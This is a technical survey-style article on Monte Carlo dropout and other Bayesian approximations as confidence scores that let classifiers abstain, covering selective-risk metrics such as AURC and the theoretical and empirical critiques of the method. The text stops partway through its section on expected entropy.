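# Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian approximations as rejection scores

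## Rejecting predictions by a confidence score

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how much to trust a neural network's prediction. It runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and then averages the outputs or measures how much they disagree. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 and gave it a Bayesian interpretation, in which the spread of the outputs approximates the spread that a full probability distribution over the network's weights would give.

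A classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) can use such an estimate to decide when to abstain. A classifier with 93% accuracy still gets seven inputs in a hundred wrong, and in medical diagnosis or malware detection somebody has to find those errors. If the estimate is good, the system can answer where trust is high and hand the remaining cases to a person. Since 2016 researchers have compared Monte Carlo dropout and related Bayesian approximations with the network's ordinary output on this task, with mixed results. Their comparisons use a few terms from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer.

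### Coverage, selective risk and the order of the scores

A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ predicts a class for the input $x$, and the selection function $g$ accepts the prediction, $g(x) = 1$, or abstains, $g(x) = 0$. Chow studied this reject option for pattern recognition in 1957, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. In practice, $g$ nearly always compares a rejection score for each prediction with a threshold, so that the system abstains on the least trusted inputs first.

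Two quantities describe the outcome on $N$ test inputs with true labels $y_i$. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 24 of the 800 wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 3%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) includes this curve for a network tested on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network erred on about 29% of the images when it answered all of them, and on about 6% when it answered only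 the half it was more confident about. A perfect confidence score would have kept the risk at zero up to a coverage of 0.71, the share of images that the network classified correctly. Rejecting inputs in arbitrary order leaves the curve flat at the overall error rate (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026).

The threshold rule uses only the order of the scores. If every score and the threshold are squared, or put through any other increasing function, the system accepts the same inputs. A score can therefore rank predictions perfectly and still be wrong as a probability. If it assigns 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two values removes all the errors, although a prediction with a score of 0.98 is never right. Conversely, a classifier with 90% accuracy and a score of 0.9 on every input is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated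 confidence matches its observed accuracy, but its scores give no help in choosing what to reject. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat ranking and calibration as independent requirements for this reason. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, cite a result by Rabanser and Papernot that the usual recalibration methods barely alter the order of the scores, so they cannot repair a bad ranking.

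### Softmax response, the score to beat

The cheapest rejection score comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad \text{softmax response}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

If the output for a photograph is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the network predicts "cat" and the softmax response is 0.7. Computing the score takes one ordinary forward pass, which the system runs anyway to make its prediction.

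Critics, including Gal and Ghahramani, objected early that softmax values are poor measures of confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that rejection requires only a coherent ranking, which softmax values may provide even if they are poor probabilities, though they knew of no rigorous explanation for why. Two years later, *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) still counted softmax response, the largest class probability, among the best scores one can extract from a trained network. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calls it the standard baseline. Any method that needs dozens of passes per input has to rank errors better than softmax response to justify the extra computation.

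### Reducing the curve to one number

Comparing whole curves by eye is awkward, so Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Sort the $N$ test predictions from most to least confident and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

and lower is better. Take five predictions which, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is about 0.197. Swapping the third and fourth predictions puts both errors at the bottom and lowers AURC to 0.13. No ranking can do better with two errors in five, so a floor of 0.13 belongs to the classifier and only the other 0.067 to the score. Geifman and colleagues call this difference the excess AURC.

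Failure AUROC is the other common measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Three of the five predictions are correct and two are wrong, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. Before the swap, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, for a failure AUROC of 0.83. After the swap, it does in all six, for a failure AUROC of 1.

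| Predictions, most to least confident | Selective risks | AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 | 0.130 | 1.00 |
| right, right, right, wrong, right | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.090 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the weakness of failure AUROC. This classifier makes one error where the others make two, and its AURC is the lowest in the table, yet it has the worst failure AUROC because its single error ranks above a correct prediction. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this problem affects Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging over many passes can change which class the network predicts, so the failure AUROCs of Monte Carlo dropout and softmax response are computed on different sets of errors. They recommend AURC as the primary measure because it counts both the errors a classifier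 makes and the ones its score fails to catch.

They also found that rounding can lower the measured performance of softmax response. Computers usually store softmax values with 32 bits, and at that precision very high values round to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer (a large image network) on CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the failure AUROC of softmax response was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with 32-bit ones. Another score can therefore appear better than softmax response only because of rounding.

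AURC is also flawed, because a handful of confident errors can decide a comparison. An error at rank $k$ raises every selective risk from $R_k$ onwards, so it adds $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$ to the total. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the same weighting in continuous form as $-\ln(1 - G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with a lower confidence. With 10,000 test inputs, an error at the top rank weighs about fourteen times as much as one in the middle.

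Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore proposed replacing AURC with the area under a generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. Their generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ inputs, where selective risk divides it by the accepted ones. The weight of an error then falls in a straight line with its rank, and the area depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC:

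$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

The values for the three rows of the table are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six image datasets using both measures, and the top three differed on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than a competing method that was more accurate and ranked errors better. They attribute this to a few very confident mistakes on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. AURC is still widely used, including for language models, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), but small differences in AURC between two good scores deserve some suspicion.

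Neither measure sets a threshold. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure for setting one that works with any rejection score. The user chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, and the procedure uses a labelled sample and a binomial bound to find a threshold that meets both. With a 2% target and a 0.1% probability of exceeding it, their CIFAR-10 classifier answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jaeger and colleagues found that it began to fail when they corrupted the images.

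### Dropout and a distribution over weights

Dropout began as a method for training neural networks, described by Srivastava and colleagues in a 2014 paper. A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number and passes it to the next layer. At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, independently of the others. The usual version also divides the remaining outputs by $1 - p$, so that the next layer receives the same total on average. In a layer of 512 units with $p = 0.5$, dropout zeroes a different random set of about 256 units at each step.

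Dropout is meant to limit overfitting, in which a network fits quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Suppose one unit in an animal classifier responds to whiskers. When dropout silences that unit, training adjusts the other units to recognise a cat from its ears or outline, so the finished network depends less on any single feature. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so every unit takes part and the same photograph always yields the same output.

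Training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and ends with a single value for each. The mid-sized image classifier that Gogulapati (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 in *ShiftGuard* has 11,173,962 weights. Many other settings of these weights would have fitted the training images about as well, but they would not all classify a new image the same way.

A straight line makes the idea easier to see. Take a child's height at ages six, seven and eight, and draw a line through the three points. Several slightly different lines pass close to all of them. At age seven they give almost the same height, and at fifteen they are far apart. Ordinary fitting keeps the best line and discards the others, along with the information that they disagree. Bayesian statistics keeps them all, and weights each by its plausibility beforehand and by how well it explains the data.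 For a network with weights $w$ and training data $D$, this weighting is the posterior,

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w),$$

and a prediction averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The average is easy to compute for a line with two parameters, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network with eleven million weights. Monte Carlo dropout is one of several ways to approximate it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps the weights fixed instead of treating them as uncertain, and has the network output a measure of uncertainty directly.

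### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide a prediction's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A hastily written digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A classifier trained only on long-haired cats may fail on a hairless one, and a few hundred photographs of hairless cats would fix this. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that epistemic uncertainty in this field usually refers to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which is why a distribution over weights seems the natural way to measure it.

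The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a record of the pen's movement might for the ambiguous digit. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict even a coin toss better than chance. Whether uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on the model.

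Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models are still plausible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that mutual information, a standard measure of disagreement, does not always match the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs an unknown fact that no amount of ordinary data would reveal but a single observation of another type would.

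The distinction matters for rejection because errors come from both ambiguous inputs and the network's lack of knowledge. If a digit is equally likely to be either of two classes, even a network that has learned everything it can will be wrong half the time, and a score that measures only lack of knowledge would accept its prediction.

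## Dropout at test time as approximate Bayesian inference

Approximating the Bayesian average requires a substitute for the posterior that is easy to sample weights from. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training fits a simple distribution over weights to the posterior, and that leaving dropout on at test time draws samples from that distribution.

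### From the posterior to the dropout loss

The argument starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose covariance function determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Gal and Ghahramani chose a covariance function that equals an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Replacing this with an average over finitely many units gives a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Stacking such processes gives a deep network of the same kind. The posterior over functions then becomes a posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$ over the weight matrices $\omega = \{W_1, \dots, W_L\}$.

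Variational inference approximates this posterior by choosing a family of simpler distributions $q(\omega)$, from which a computer can easily sample, and searching the family for the member closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani's family takes one fixed matrix $M_i$ for each layer and sets random columns of it to zero:

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, \dots), \qquad z_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p_i \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - p_i \end{cases}$$

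Column $j$ holds the weights on the connections from unit $j$ of the layer below, so zeroing the column has the same effect as dropping that unit. (Gal and Ghahramani write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit. The formulas here use the dropout rate instead.) Take a layer with two incoming units, a dropout rate of 0.5 and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The distribution $q$ gives probability 1/4 to each of four matrices: $M$, $M$ with its left column set to zero, $M$ with its right column set to zero, and a matrix of zeros.

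Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they move apart. The divergence between $q$ and the posterior contains the unknown posterior, but a standard identity shows that minimising it is equivalent to minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(\omega) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big),$$

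where the posterior no longer appears. The sum over the $N$ training examples is small when weights drawn from $q$ predict the training labels well. The remaining term penalises $q$ for straying from the prior $p(\omega)$, a Gaussian centred on zero.

Gal and Ghahramani approximate both parts. In place of each integral they draw a single set of weights $\hat\omega_n$ from $q$ and compute $-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n)$, an estimate that is right on average. Drawing from $q$ means drawing a dropout mask, the list of units to switch off, so this quantity is the ordinary classification loss of a training step with dropout. The divergence from the prior becomes, approximately, a sum of squared weights. After division by $N$, the objective for a classifier is

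$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left( \frac{(1-p_i)\, l^2}{2N}\, \|M_i\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2N}\, \|m_i\|^2 \right).$$

The vectors $m_i$ are the layers' biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, and the prior has variance $1/l^2$. The loss is the usual one for training with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Anyone who trains a classifier this way therefore fits $q$ to a posterior, even without intending to.

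To make a prediction, $q$ takes the posterior's place in the Bayesian average, and $T$ random draws replace the integral:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, q(\omega)\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \hat\omega_t)$$

Each draw is one forward pass with a random dropout mask. Srivastava and colleagues had already discussed averaging over these masks as a form of model averaging, and had offered a single pass without dropout, using rescaled weights, as an approximation that needs less computation. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani added the Bayesian interpretation of the spread across passes.

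### Conditions on the result, and the classification case

Gal and Ghahramani stress that the result holds for any depth and any non-linear function between layers, and that it requires no change to how people use dropout, though it does require dropout before every weight layer. Many image classifiers have dropout only before the last layer, and for those the derivation applies only if all the other weights are treated as fixed.

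The prior also depends on the size of the training set. Matching the objective to ordinary weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ gives $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2 / 2N$ for a classifier, so collecting more data without changing $\lambda$ tightens the prior. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a dropout rate of 0.5, the prior variance $1/l^2$ is 0.05 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for 5,000 images.

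The most consequential assumption is the choice of variational family. Variational inference finds the closest member of the family, which may still be far from the posterior. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out that training adjusts only the matrices $M_i$, while the dropout rates stay at the values the user chose. The data therefore influence where $q$ is centred but not, directly, how widely it spreads.

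In regression, the total predictive variance is the sample variance of the passes plus a constant $1/\tau$ for noise in the observations. A classifier has no such constant, because the class probabilities represent the noise. If every pass gives 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the passes agree completely, but the prediction is as uncertain as it can be.

The Bayesian average changes a classifier's confidence because softmax is non-linear. With two classes, cat and dog, the probability of cat depends only on the gap between the raw outputs, cat minus dog. Suppose the ordinary pass gives a gap of 8 for an image unlike anything in the training data, so the softmax response is 0.9997. If three stochastic passes give gaps of 20, 8 and −4, the average gap is also 8, but the probabilities are about 1, 1 and 0.02, which average 0.67. Gal and Ghahramani used a similar sketch to argue that a high softmax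 value far from the training data does not show that the network is certain.

### Running the method

For a classifier trained with dropout and weight decay, the procedure for one input $x$ is as follows.

1. Put the whole network in evaluation mode, then switch the dropout layers back on.
2. Draw a fresh random mask for every dropout layer, run $x$ through the network, and store the class probabilities.
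3. Repeat step 2 until there are $T$ sets of probabilities.
4. Average the $T$ sets. The class with the highest averaged probability is the prediction.
5. Compute a rejection score from the averaged probabilities or from the spread of the $T$ sets.

If the network already uses dropout, the method needs no new parameters and no change to training. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses it to separate genuine astronomical detections from false ones, taking the average of the forward passes' outputs as the probability and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty.

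Each additional active dropout layer adds randomness, and its position also affects the results. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, found that dropout directly before the last linear layer makes the spread grow with the size of the network's output, and that further non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this effect. The derivation also doesn't apply when dropout layers are added to a network trained without them, because the weights never minimised the dropout loss. For this reason, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) inserts dropout after each batch normalisation in an image-style network and retrains the network from scratch.

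Batch normalisation can spoil the estimate. This common type of layer rescales each unit's output by a mean and a variance. In training mode it computes them from the current batch of inputs, and in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training. In many software libraries one command switches both dropout and batch normalisation, so a user who returns the whole network to training mode to get dropout also changes the normalisation. The output for one photograph then depends on the other photographs in its batch, and every pass slightly alters the stored averages. The spread therefore includes noise unrelated to dropout or the derivation. Step 1 of the procedure avoids this problem.

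The predicted class may come from the ordinary pass or from the average over dropout passes, and the two can disagree. Suppose dropout acts only before the last layer and three representative passes give cat-minus-dog gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and −4. The ordinary pass gives the average gap, about −0.33, so it predicts dog, with a probability of 0.42 for cat. The three passes give cat probabilities of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.02, which average 0.55, so the averaged prediction is cat. Taking the class from the ordinary pass and using the dropout passes only for the score keeps accuracy the same as the baseline's, so the comparison with softmax response depends only on the scores. Taking the class from the average may improve accuracy, but it gives the two methods different sets of errors, as Jaeger and colleagues warned. A study's results are hard to interpret if it does not state which class it used.

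### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Users of MC dropout still rely on its Bayesian interpretation. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, for example, describes it as a numerical approximation to the Bayesian predictive posterior. If that is right, forward passes should disagree less as the training set grows, because more data leaves fewer plausible weight settings.

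Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout does not behave this way. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the objection as a lemma. If a network is trained with a fixed dropout rate on a dataset, then trained again on the same dataset with every example repeated a thousand times, the average loss over the data is the same. The best weights are therefore the same, and so is the distribution over predictions that the dropout masks generate. A Bayesian model that treats each example as an independent observation would count a thousand times as much evidence and become far more certain. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also holds the regularisation fixed, whereas under Gal and Ghahramani's formula weight decay should shrink as $1/N$. Correcting the weight decay would change the weights a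 little, but the masks would still remove the same share of units.

A single linear unit shows where the problem comes from. Let the output be $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with each input dropped at rate $p$ and the survivors divided by $1-p$. The variance over masks is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2.$$

With weights 2 and 1, both inputs equal to 1 and $p = 0.5$, the four possible outputs are 6, 4, 2 and 0, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 5. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights, and the spread stops changing once the weights settle. In Bayesian linear regression, the standard deviation would keep falling roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The formula also shows the scaling that Verdoja and Kyrki observed, since doubling the inputs doubles both the output and its spread. In their experiments on larger networks, as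 in the linear analysis, neither the amount of training data nor its variance affected the estimate.

The evidence is more mixed for classifiers. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) trained fully connected networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the epistemic uncertainty from MC dropout fell with more data for a given network. Softmax may explain the difference. A classifier's raw outputs tend to grow with more training data, and softmax pushes large outputs towards 0 and 1, where changing the dropout mask barely affects them. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty neither rose nor fell steadily with the size of the training set. It dipped for large networks trained on few images, where it should be highest. Ensembles of separately trained networks showed the same dip, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

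The main reply to Osband is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does for each layer during training. On synthetic regression data, the epistemic standard deviation decreased as the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, and the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The lemma doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed rate. However, the result may still not follow a real posterior closely. In the linear example, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the standard deviation, while a thousandfold increase in data would shrink that of Bayesian linear regression by a factor of about 32. Changes in the weights would have to account for the rest of the reduction. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a learned rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how much error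 remains.

### A distribution made of isolated points

The mathematics of the derivation is also disputed. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found two faults in the Bayesian theory of dropout. Only one applies to MC dropout, though people sometimes attribute both to it. Ghahramani was also an author of the original argument.

Gal and Ghahramani used an ordinary Gaussian prior, so their method avoids the problems of an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite. Kingma and colleagues used an improper prior in 2015 for Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off. Their prior puts infinite mass around zero for each weight. Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior then generally cannot be normalised, which leaves Gaussian dropout with no proper posterior to approximate.

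MC dropout has a different fault, which is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $q$ and the posterior is undefined. The distribution $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, such as the four matrices in the example above, but a Gaussian prior and its posterior both give any finite set of points probability zero. The ratio of densities used to compute the divergence therefore does not exist. To avoid this problem, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian in the appendix to their paper, and Gal's thesis proposed rounding the prior to a fine grid instead.

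Hron and colleagues proved that the two repairs lead to the same objective. As the Gaussians narrow or the grid becomes finer, both divergences grow without bound, but the growing part does not depend on the distributions being compared. Once it is subtracted, both converge to a well-defined limit, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients are identical to those Gal and Ghahramani's training already used, so the algorithm is unchanged, but the interpretation is weaker. Quasi-KL is not a true divergence, need not be zero at its minimum, and lacks the link that ordinary variational inference has to the probability of the data under the model. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users have to find the prior's settings by trial and error on held-out data. They leave open whether minimising the objective yields a sensible approximation to the posterior.

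Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, called the method essentially non-Bayesian. They tested it on a regression model with ten weights, and generated the data from that same model so that the true weights and the exact posterior were both known. Dropout turns ten fitted weights into $2^{10} = 1024$ possible models, one for each pattern of zeros. None of the 1024 matched the true model, so the dropout distribution gave the true model a probability of zero, and the divergence between that distribution and the exact posterior was infinite. Gaussian approximations to the posterior had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

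The infinite divergence is weak evidence against MC dropout, because any finite set of points has an infinite divergence from the posterior, even a thousand exact samples from it. Le Folgoc and colleagues have a better argument, which concerns where the points lie. Training fixes one vector of weights, and the other 1023 models are copies of it with some entries set to zero, so the data influence the arrangement of the points only through that vector. MC dropout therefore produces many peaks even if the true posterior has only one, and if the posterior has two peaks far apart, it has no way to place points at both. On this view, the multiple peaks that Gal and Ghahramani expected in their predictive distribution result from the method's design.

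Le Folgoc and colleagues also describe MC dropout as using a different Bayesian model from the one the user started with. In this model, each weight has a switch with a prior probability of being on, which expresses a belief that many weights are zero. Training finds one best value for the weights, as ordinary training does, but doesn't update the switch probabilities. At test time the method samples the switches from the prior, so the randomness in its predictions comes from a prior that is never updated from the data.

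### A regression test with a gap in the data

If the theoretical objections are right and the data do not shape the spread, the spread should not widen where data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* on synthetic curves, each a sine wave plus a random quadratic. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points with a small amount of random noise.

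The comparison covered a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an MC dropout network. The Gaussian process could be solved without sampling weights. The Bayesian network had two hidden layers, and a standard algorithm sampled its weights from the posterior itself. The MC dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units, with a dropout rate of 0.15 on those layers. All three fitted the curve better with more data. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow around the training points and widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. With four times as much noise, they widened across the whole range but still did not bulge in the gap.

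A two-dimensional version gave the same result. Djupskås and colleagues cut a circular hole in the training data and placed rapid oscillations inside it, so that no method could predict them. The Gaussian process, fitted to 500 points, had a higher variance in the hole. The dropout network, fitted to 10,000 points, had the same variance in the hole as elsewhere, despite its large errors there.

Repeating the one-dimensional experiment with different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights, changed the fitted curve but left the variance flat each time. The separately trained networks agreed near the data and diverged in the gap, so pooling their predictions gave an interval that widened there, much as the Bayesian intervals did. The resemblance was closer when the networks were trained without dropout. The useful disagreement therefore came mostly from training several networks,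 which MC dropout was meant to avoid, and little of it came from the dropout masks.

These results conflict with Gal and Ghahramani's own demonstration. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then made predictions far beyond the last measurement. The MC dropout prediction was implausible there, but its spread was wide enough to serve as a warning. The linear formula may explain the difference between the two studies. A network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, tends to continue in a straight line outside its data, so its outputs can become large, and the spread grows with them. In a gap between data points, the outputs stay moderate, and so does the spread. On this explanation, the spread at Mauna Loa was wide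 because the outputs were large, not because the predictions were far from the data.

Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone can reject the method outright, and their study has clear limits. It used small networks on regression tasks with artificial data. The dropout network used ReLU and the Bayesian network a smoother activation, tanh, so dropout was not the only difference. The dropout networks also fitted rather poorly, with a mean squared error that averaged 0.384 over 100 seeds on data scaled to a variance of 1, although some of that error presumably came from the gap. None of the experiments involved a classifier, where softmax changes how spread in the raw outputs appears in the probabilities.

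### Ranking errors without a posterior

Rejection depends only on the order of the scores, so a fault that affects all inputs equally does no harm. Osband's objection is mostly of this type. It concerns how a network's spread should change with more data, but a deployed classifier has one training set, and a spread three times too wide for every input does not change the ranking. The undefined divergence and the zero probability of the true model do not bear on the order either.

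The flat intervals in the regression study are more serious for a rejection score because they affect how predictions are ranked. In the two-dimensional experiment, the largest errors lay in the hole, and a rule that rejected the predictions with the highest variance would have been unlikely to reject them. The spread also grows with the size of the output, which can distort the ranking by making some predictions look less certain for reasons unrelated to how much the network has learned about those inputs. Both faults probably matter most for inputs unlike the training data. When test images come from the same source as the training images, as in most published comparisons, fewer of them fall in gaps in the training data.

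There is also reason to expect MC dropout to find some errors even if the Bayesian argument fails, because the passes show how much a prediction depends on particular units. If a network recognises a cat by its ears, outline, fur and whiskers, its prediction will survive the loss of any one of these. A prediction that rests on a single feature will change from pass to pass, and such predictions may well be wrong more often. The prediction for an ambiguous digit near the boundary between two classes will also change, so disagreement between passes mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This is a defect in a measure of missing knowledge but harmless in a rejection score. Hron and colleagues take a similar view of Gaussian dropout, which they think can still give good results, though not for Bayesian reasons.

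Softmax response already ranks most ambiguous inputs low. MC dropout can improve on it only where the two rankings differ, and it helps most on wrong predictions that have a high softmax response but change when some units are dropped.

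## Scores computed from the sampled predictions

After $T$ stochastic passes, an input has $T$ lists of class probabilities, and the system has to turn them into one number before it can rank that input against others. Write $p_{t,k}$ for the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $k$, and $K$ for the number of classes. Most of the scores use the averaged probability

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}.$$

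Three inputs to a two-class classifier, with two passes each, show how the scores differ. For input A, both passes give (0.5, 0.5). For input B, one pass gives (0.95, 0.05) and the other gives (0.55, 0.45). For input C, both passes give (0.9, 0.1). All entropies below use natural logarithms.

### Scores from the averaged probabilities

The simplest score is the largest averaged probability, $\max_k \bar p_k$, which is 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.9 for C. It is like softmax response, but uses the average over passes instead of the ordinary pass. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), a study of classifiers for court cases, calls it the sampled maximum probability. The score falls both when the individual passes give less certain predictions and when their predictions conflict, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases. For example, two passes of (0.75, 0.25) would give the same 0.75 as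 the two very different passes for B.

If the system takes its predicted class from the ordinary pass, the largest averaged probability may belong to a different class, so the score should be the averaged probability of the predicted class.

Predictive entropy uses the whole averaged distribution:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k.$$

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. The values for A, B and C are 0.693, 0.562 and 0.325. With two classes, entropy rises steadily as the larger probability falls towards 0.5, so predictive entropy and the largest averaged probability always rank inputs identically. With three or more classes the rankings can differ, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. For example, (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher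 largest probability than (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) and a wider margin over the next class, but its entropy is also higher, 1.23 against 0.69. A system that rejects by entropy therefore abstains on it first.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) objects that entropy does not depend on which class has which probability. A correct prediction of (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) and a wrong one of (0.34, 0.65, 0.01) have the same entropy. The largest probability is also 0.65 in both cases, so the objection applies equally to softmax response. No score with this property can separate the two predictions. The paper trains a second model to estimate the probability of the true class.

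Jaeger and colleagues also include a score that skips softmax. It averages each class's raw output $z_{t,k}$ over the passes and takes the largest average. Adding 3 to every raw output raises this score by 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score retains information about the size of the outputs that softmax discards.

### Expected entropy and mutual information

Averaging the passes before computing the entropy mixes doubt within each pass with disagreement between passes. Reversing the order of the two steps gives the expected entropy,

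$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k}\ln p_{t,k},$$

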